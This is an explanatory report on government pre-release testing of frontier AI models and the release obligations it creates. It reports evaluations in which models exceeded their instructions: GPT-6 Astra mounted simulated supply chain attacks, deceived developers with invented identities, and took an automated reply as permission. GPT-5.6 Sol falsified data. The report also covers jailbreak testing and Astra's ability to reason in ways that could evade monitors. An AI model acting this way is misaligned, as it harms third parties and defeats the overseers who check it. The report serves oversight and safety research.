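# Government pre-release access to frontier AI models and its effect on later release obligations

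## What government pre-release access is and how it began

Government pre-release access is the practice of letting public officials test an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, does most of this testing. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it. The practice grew out of promises and summit statements in 2023, and by May 2026 five large developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI early access: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

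### Models, releases and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have defined the term in different ways. The promises that the White House obtained from companies in July 2023 covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, highlighted at the time. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used computing power. Until officials wrote a better definition, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, bases its definition on cyber capability.

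The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A rule based on capability is closer to the actual concern, but nobody knows whether a model exceeds a capability threshold until someone has tested it. Such a rule therefore works only if officials, or testers they trust, can access the model early.

AI developers usually release a new model in stages, a practice called staged release. A developer first uses the model inside the company, where staff test it and often work with it. It may then give the model to trusted partners, such as software firms or infrastructure operators, and only later open it to anyone who signs up or pays. The word "release" is therefore ambiguous, since a model can have dozens of corporate users before the public has access.

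An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. The answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. The benchmark is meant to measure "uplift", which is how much help a person gets beyond what they already know. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. They answered most questions even when they had recognised the possible dual use. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them will score well whether or not it has the ability being tested.

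A safeguard is a measure meant to stop users from misusing a model's abilities, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its answers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a refusal, defeated the built-in protections of the publicly available models it tested that April. Testers therefore want to know what a model could do without safeguards and, separately, how well the safeguards hold. For the first purpose, developers often give them a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some refusals or filters removed, which may be more dangerous than any version customers will get.

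### The two institutes

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to reach voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign models, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of these duties lets it approve or forbid a release. The department also made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. These are odd roles for a tester, and they affect how much weight outsiders can give its findings.

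After Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*), CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It signed all the agreements discussed below under its older names. By 8 November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to the version in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a weaker source because it is an aggregator's retelling, reports a budget of $10 million a year and the departure of two directors since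 April.

UK AISI is much larger. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It tests models before and after launch, researches safeguards and ways of controlling AI systems, and gives grants to outside teams. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

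### From promises to agreements, 2023 to 2025

The first American step was a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced them on 21 July 2023, and Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) reported that they were meant to ensure that the companies' products were safe before release. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists security testing before deployment first among them. JD Supra noted that the commitments were non-binding. The companies promised in general terms to test their models, with insiders and outsiders, and to share information about risks, which falls short of giving the government a working copy of a model.

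Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, made some reporting mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department had to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and how they protected them; who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how securely; and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance on such tests was issued, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, and whether the model might copy itself.

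This was a duty to report, not a duty to provide access. The two are easy to confuse, and Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction explaining that companies were to submit the results of their own tests and that the government was not going to run independent ones.

The idea that governments should do the testing was launched internationally three days after the order, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, they accepted that tests for dangerous capabilities should take place before and after deployment, and that governments had an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders carried them out.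 The UK government's summary of the summit went further and described an agreement on "state-led testing" before release. Its press release described a move away from leaving the judgement of safety "solely with the companies". The statement is weaker than both descriptions, because it does not require any company to hand over a model or say what should happen if a test goes badly.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at the summit. By 5 February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before deployment.

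The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, did not sign its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, until 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release" (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute planned to work closely with its British partner and suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover the other frontier developers.

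At the end of 2024 the United States had both a compulsory reporting rule and a voluntary access scheme. Trump ended the compulsory rule when he rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On 3 June 2025 Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and declared that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The voluntary scheme, which asked little of the companies, proved easier for a hostile administration to keep than the binding rule. CAISI dropped "safety" from its name and focused more narrowly on security threats, but it remained responsible for making agreements with developers and testing their models.

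### Mythos Preview and the agreements of May 2026

By most accounts, one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, moved the administration from tolerating this scheme to wanting more of it. Anthropic announced the model in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public, having found it unusually good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme through which it shared the model, credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic did not intend to make this model generally available but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better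 safeguards. Anthropic did publish a 244-page account of the model's capabilities, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

This was awkward for Washington. A private company had a tool that could help defend the electricity grid and the banks, or attack them, and the company was choosing who got it. Some agencies wanted access, but the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were in court. Officials quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had mixed feelings. One accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" but also said the government had a duty to test every model to know how far the technology had advanced.

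Anthropic's restraint also did not guarantee that other developers would show the same restraint. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) inferred that the next developer with such a model might be less careful.

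The change became public in the first week of May. On May 4, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models. According to Semafor, the idea borrowed from Britain's approach. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and talked of releasing models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

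Mythos probably sped this up more than it started it. One source told Axios that a related plan, for the Pentagon to test models that government bodies use, began before Mythos was released. CAISI had already been testing unreleased models.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, which went beyond the unclassified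 work Lutnick had assigned to CAISI a year earlier. Amazon and Meta, which had signed the 2023 promises, were not among the five.

The order Trump finally signed on 2 June was milder than Hassett's remark had suggested. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* records pushback from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. The order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted, so early access remained voluntary.

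Choosing to give the government early access may still have consequences. A developer can be under three kinds of release obligation: what the law requires, what the company has promised, and what officials, customers or the public have come to expect. A government preview can add to the promises and expectations without changing the legal requirements. People outside the company also learn that the model exists and may know roughly when it is due, so they may notice a postponement that would once have been an internal matter. What does a developer owe officials who have seen its model, and does their having seen it make the release harder to postpone?

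## How officials test an unreleased model

What officials learn from early access depends mostly on what the developer gives them and how long they have it. A demonstration and two months with a copy of the model without safeguards both count as early access, but they support very different conclusions.

### One preview, from May to September 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of pre-release government testing. It describes how UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and GPT-5, a new general-purpose model, to see whether a determined user could get past the protections against biological misuse. The testers started in May, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and three months before it released GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as ongoing work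 not tied to either launch, and mentions no formal notice of the kind a regulator would require.

Officials and the developer need to agree on terms before testing can begin. NIST (2026) summarised the American terms in slides for an advisory committee. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after deployment and shares its results with the developer in confidence, and the developer waives its terms of service. Without the waiver, testers would breach those terms by trying a jailbreak. They might also lose their accounts, so OpenAI switched off its banning system for the UK AISI team.

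OpenAI gave the British team its internal rules on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and "helpful-only" models, which have reduced safeguards. The team could also read the reasoning of the monitor models used to detect dangerous conversations. During testing, OpenAI turned off some protections so that the team could attack the others separately.

UK AISI then attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the cycle repeated. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations for harmful content.

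According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safety rules, by then required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. The wording implies that the team could still find such jailbreaks. OpenAI released both products while the testing continued, and it does not mention UK AISI approving or refusing a release.

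Publication was the last step. OpenAI posted its account on 12 September, after both launches, and Anthropic posted a similar one the same day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement that followed, credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same. The public therefore knows about these faults largely as the developers chose to describe them.

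### What each form of access shows

| Form of access | What testers can learn | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What the developer chooses to show | How the model handles tasks the developer did not pick |
| Remote access to the customer version | How the product responds to the testers' own questions and attacks | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Remote access with internal signals, such as written reasoning or filter scores | Which protection stopped an attack, and whether the model suspected a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
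| Reduced-safeguard version | What the model can do without those protections | How easily an ordinary user could reach that ability |
| Weights | What the model can do after retraining, and how it performs on the government's own computers | How well the developer's filters and monitoring work around it |

A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows why the second row is a problem. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, and OpenAI compares the results with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Someone testing only the customer version could not tell whether the model was well below or well above the expert baseline.

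Reduced-safeguard versions largely remove that uncertainty. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also showed them its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close a failed attempt had come.

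Such deep access lets testers work faster, but it also makes it harder to judge public risk from their results. OpenAI noted that real attackers don't have its internal documents or accounts exempt from bans, and that some of UK AISI's discoveries would have been much harder for them to make.

Access can also have unplanned gaps. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it received summaries of the model's reasoning through the standard developer interface. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing, according to the system card. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tested the same model, could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

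Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2025 account mentions handing over weights. Developers have a reason to avoid doing so, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Governments have a similar worry about their test questions, which may be secret. CAISI has started looking for a technical solution, and *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

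Testing a model with reduced safeguards can itself be dangerous. In 2026 the AI Security Institute ran seven models through two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, to compare an old test with a new one. It had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks and, as OpenAI explained, left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. This made the test more realistic but less contained. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. The institute had told the models which networks they could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and it listed that omission as a possible cause.

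### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

To judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, a tester has to know the correct answers, which may be secret. The agreements of May 2026 therefore support testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information to write the questions and mark the answers. However, a developer's staff without security clearances may learn only that something is wrong, which makes the problem harder to fix.

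CAISI gets much of this expertise from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024. The founding members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend CAISI specialists and equipment, and they develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together. Their work includes nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

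The taskforce also has a purpose beyond safety. One of its goals, according to NIST's slides, is to give findings to partners in the national security community for use in their own missions. An agency that helps test a model for dangerous cyber skills may also want to use those skills.

A specialist agency can help a developer build safeguards. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, together developed a classifier for nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* says the company has deployed it on conversations with its Claude models. The company reported good early results and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

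CAISI's own testing covers more than weapons risks. The NIST slides describe automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, alongside cyber, chemical and biological evaluations. CAISI also tests whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. For these tests, it built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. CAISI built another system to measure how much effort an attacker needs to exploit a model, because fixed security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

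It is unknown how many of CAISI's evaluations took place before the model's release. NIST's May 2026 count of more than 40 appears to include tests done both before and after release, with no breakdown. NIST described some of the models as still unreleased, but that group excludes any model that CAISI tested before release and the developer then launched. The number of pre-release evaluations could be a handful or most of the 40. It is also hard to tell from the count how thorough the tests were, since an "evaluation" might be a few days of automated questions or months of attacks.

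*US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 news summary, reported that the administration had not disclosed the details of the testing agreements or any controls it expected to impose in response to test results.

### Faults found and fixed

Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) described a plan for the American and British institutes to cooperate. That cooperation led to joint tests late in 2024, first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1.

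The clearest examples of a government test leading to a fix come from summer 2025. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release that July. It found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built a working demonstration that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

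This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because the testers found the flaws in a product people were already using. Early access helped by letting CAISI start learning the architecture sooner.

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to stop jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. They found weaknesses then and more after deployment. Anthropic patched some individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a deeper fault, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A change on that scale is presumably easier to make before customers depend on the system.

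Both accounts come from companies with an interest in appearing cooperative and secure, and neither includes the number of reported weaknesses that remained unfixed at launch.

### Simulated cyberattacks

The most detailed published results come from UK AISI's cyber tests, which are of two kinds. The first is a set of narrow problems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The second is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must work through many steps without help.

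Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that worried officials in Washington in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. UK AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's report, says that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

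OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. It scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, whose score differed from its earlier one probably because UK AISI had changed the set of tasks. These results don't establish which model is better at hacking. With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly finish three.

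The Last Ones represents a small and weakly defended network, so UK AISI spent five months building a harder one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the new range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. An American security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route to the target. The institute expected every model released in 2026 to fail the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

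UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and nearly 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

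The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the institute said that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. The jump from no successes to 23 out of 23 on the same range is hard to attribute to the test conditions, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test.

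TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* includes OpenAI's statement that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model, with stricter safeguards than the tested version, two weeks before the results came out.

### Attacks nobody asked for

UK AISI has also tested whether a model will exceed its instructions. For GPT-6 Astra, it designed a simulation based on real cases in which models had mounted supply chain attacks by tampering with software that other people rely on. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which several attempts had already failed and an internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so the model had no real connection.

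Astra often went after targets outside the exercise. It invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into simulated public projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply chain attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, more than three weeks before these figures, gave a lower rate for Astra of 12% (60 of 499 runs). UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card was published, which may explain the difference, but neither source reconciles the two figures.

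When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the system card's figure fell to 2 of 500. Astra also often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

In UK AISI's simulation, Astra behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's own tests found the opposite. In one test, OpenAI hid a decoy target in the equipment surrounding a very hard hacking exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI judged Astra to be better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as its developers intend.

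Both findings may be right. Completing a supply chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of Astra's higher rate may reflect greater ability. Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Even so, a government that read only the developer's results would have seen less cause for concern, which is a strong reason for officials to write their own tests as well as review the company's.

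### What a short test misses

Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days, including two with high-volume use and visible reasoning. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

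UK AISI also tested Astra but ran short of time. It found that the model had abilities that could help it escape monitoring. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. UK AISI did not complete tests of whether Astra could get past monitors while carrying out long tasks, so the system card does not include the institute's findings on whether these abilities would work in practice.

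Extra staff or computers can solve only part of this problem. A median Zero Energy run with GPT-6 Astra would have taken more than half of Apollo's three days. Testers can do many runs at once, but they still need time to read the results, notice something odd and design another test. CAISI's discovery at OpenAI depended on a second look at flaws it had first set aside as harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from their 2025 work that sustained collaboration finds more than a single evaluation before launch.

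The time that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement from the institute's parent department, DSIT. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. If safeguards keep improving, testers will find fewer jailbreaks in a test of fixed length, and a clean result may show only that they ran out of time.

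Even with a longer window, such as 30 days, officials would still need to have the right test ready. Zero Energy took five months to build. UK AISI could write its simulation of a supply chain attack for Astra because earlier models had already carried out such attacks on real projects. The institute describes finding failures that no previous model has shown as an urgent and unsolved technical question.

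## What a developer commits to when it gives access

The 30-day window comes from Executive Order 14409, which is public and imposes no obligations on developers. The agreements under which developers hand over their models probably require more, but the public knows them mainly from announcements and slides. Working out what a developer owes officials means comparing several documents that differ widely in how binding they are, and some of them are unpublished.

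### Law, contract, promise and expectation

A developer's commitments differ in what happens if it breaks them. Breaking a law can bring a penalty from the state, and breaking a contract lets the other party sue. A company that breaks a public promise loses trust and good press, but usually doesn't end up in court. An expectation is formally weaker still, because nobody promised anything, though disappointed officials may have other ways to make a company regret its choice.

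| Document | Kind | Is the text public? | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Law, but for federal agencies | Yes | Nothing; it creates an option |
| CAISI agreements with five developers (2024, renegotiated; May 2026) | Written agreement, apparently not an enforceable contract | No; announcements and slides only | Access before and after release |
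| Framework under the order (August 2026) | Voluntary arrangement, backed by expectation | No; press accounts only | Reportedly, near-final closed models for up to 30 days |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2026) | Public promise | Yes | Room for outside evaluators inside the company |
| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Public promise | Yes | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
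| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Expectation | No; press accounts only | A limited first release |

An executive order directs the executive branch. Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers' binding duties come from laws such as the European Union's AI Act and state statutes in California and New York.

Almost no commitments fall into the contract category, because the 2024 memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson reported. Individual clauses, most obviously those on confidentiality, could still be enforceable, depending on wording that outsiders can't check. The closest thing to a known contractual term is the developer's waiver of its terms of service, which gives up rights against the testers.

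Expectations have already affected a release. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and the company decided to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI had been keeping officials informed about the model's capabilities. In a memo to employees, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The Information first reported the memo, which appears in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

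Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden saw similar pressure in the order itself. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, they found no penalty for staying out, but warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer that sells a lot to federal agencies therefore has more to lose by declining than one that sells nothing to them, although the order treats them alike.

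### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers frontier models and puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only among those to consult, and it doesn't mention CAISI.

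Under 3(a), officials must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others.

It isn't entirely clear what the director determines. Grammatically, the director sets the threshold, but Levi and colleagues took the role to include deciding whether a particular model meets it. The difference matters little if the threshold is a test score and much more if it leaves room for judgement. Either way, the order's only criterion is cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside section 3, though CAISI could still test it under its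 own agreement with the developer.

**Asking whether a model is covered, 3(b)(i).** A developer can't run a classified benchmark itself, so the framework must let it ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) advised companies building models with strong cyber capabilities to expect to need such contact with the government. A developer therefore has to reveal a model's existence to officials to find out whether the voluntary process applies.

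Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, developers must be able to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order does not specify the form of access, so a developer could offer anything from remote use of the customer version to a copy of the weights.

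**Confidentiality and intellectual property, also 3(b)(ii).** Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These would mostly restrict the government, covering who may see the model, how agencies must guard it against theft, what they may disclose and what else they may do with it. The limits on use could matter to a developer because some of the testing agencies may want the model for their own missions.

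The order leaves the details to the framework. Latham & Watkins expected many developers' decisions about taking part to depend heavily on limits to the government's access to weights and other proprietary information. The Congressional Research Service also warned that sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal systems, which attackers might target, and that participants might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable right against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to sue under some other law or agreement.

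**Joint selection of trusted partners, 3(b)(iii).** The framework must also let developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing which trusted partners get early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Another part of the order requires CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These groups are therefore plausible partners.

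Anthropic chose who got Claude Mythos Preview, but a developer using the framework would share that choice with officials. The clause doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. This is arguably the largest concession in section 3, because it gives officials a part in distributing a model, in addition to the information they get from access. Tom's Hardware quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who worried that an administration could use such a role against companies it was in conflict with.

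Under section 3(c), "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but the clause doesn't ban one, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority other laws already give their agencies. The clause did not protect Anthropic from a Commerce Department directive later in June, after which the company suspended access to two of its models.

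### Counting back from release

The 30 days in the access clause are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, as Latham & Watkins pointed out. The word "other" in "other trusted partners" suggests that the order treats the government as a trusted partner too, and the first to get access. News reports often shorten the clause to "30 days before release", which most readers will take to mean public release. If a developer releases in stages, officials' access has to start earlier than that reading implies, by the length of the partner stage.

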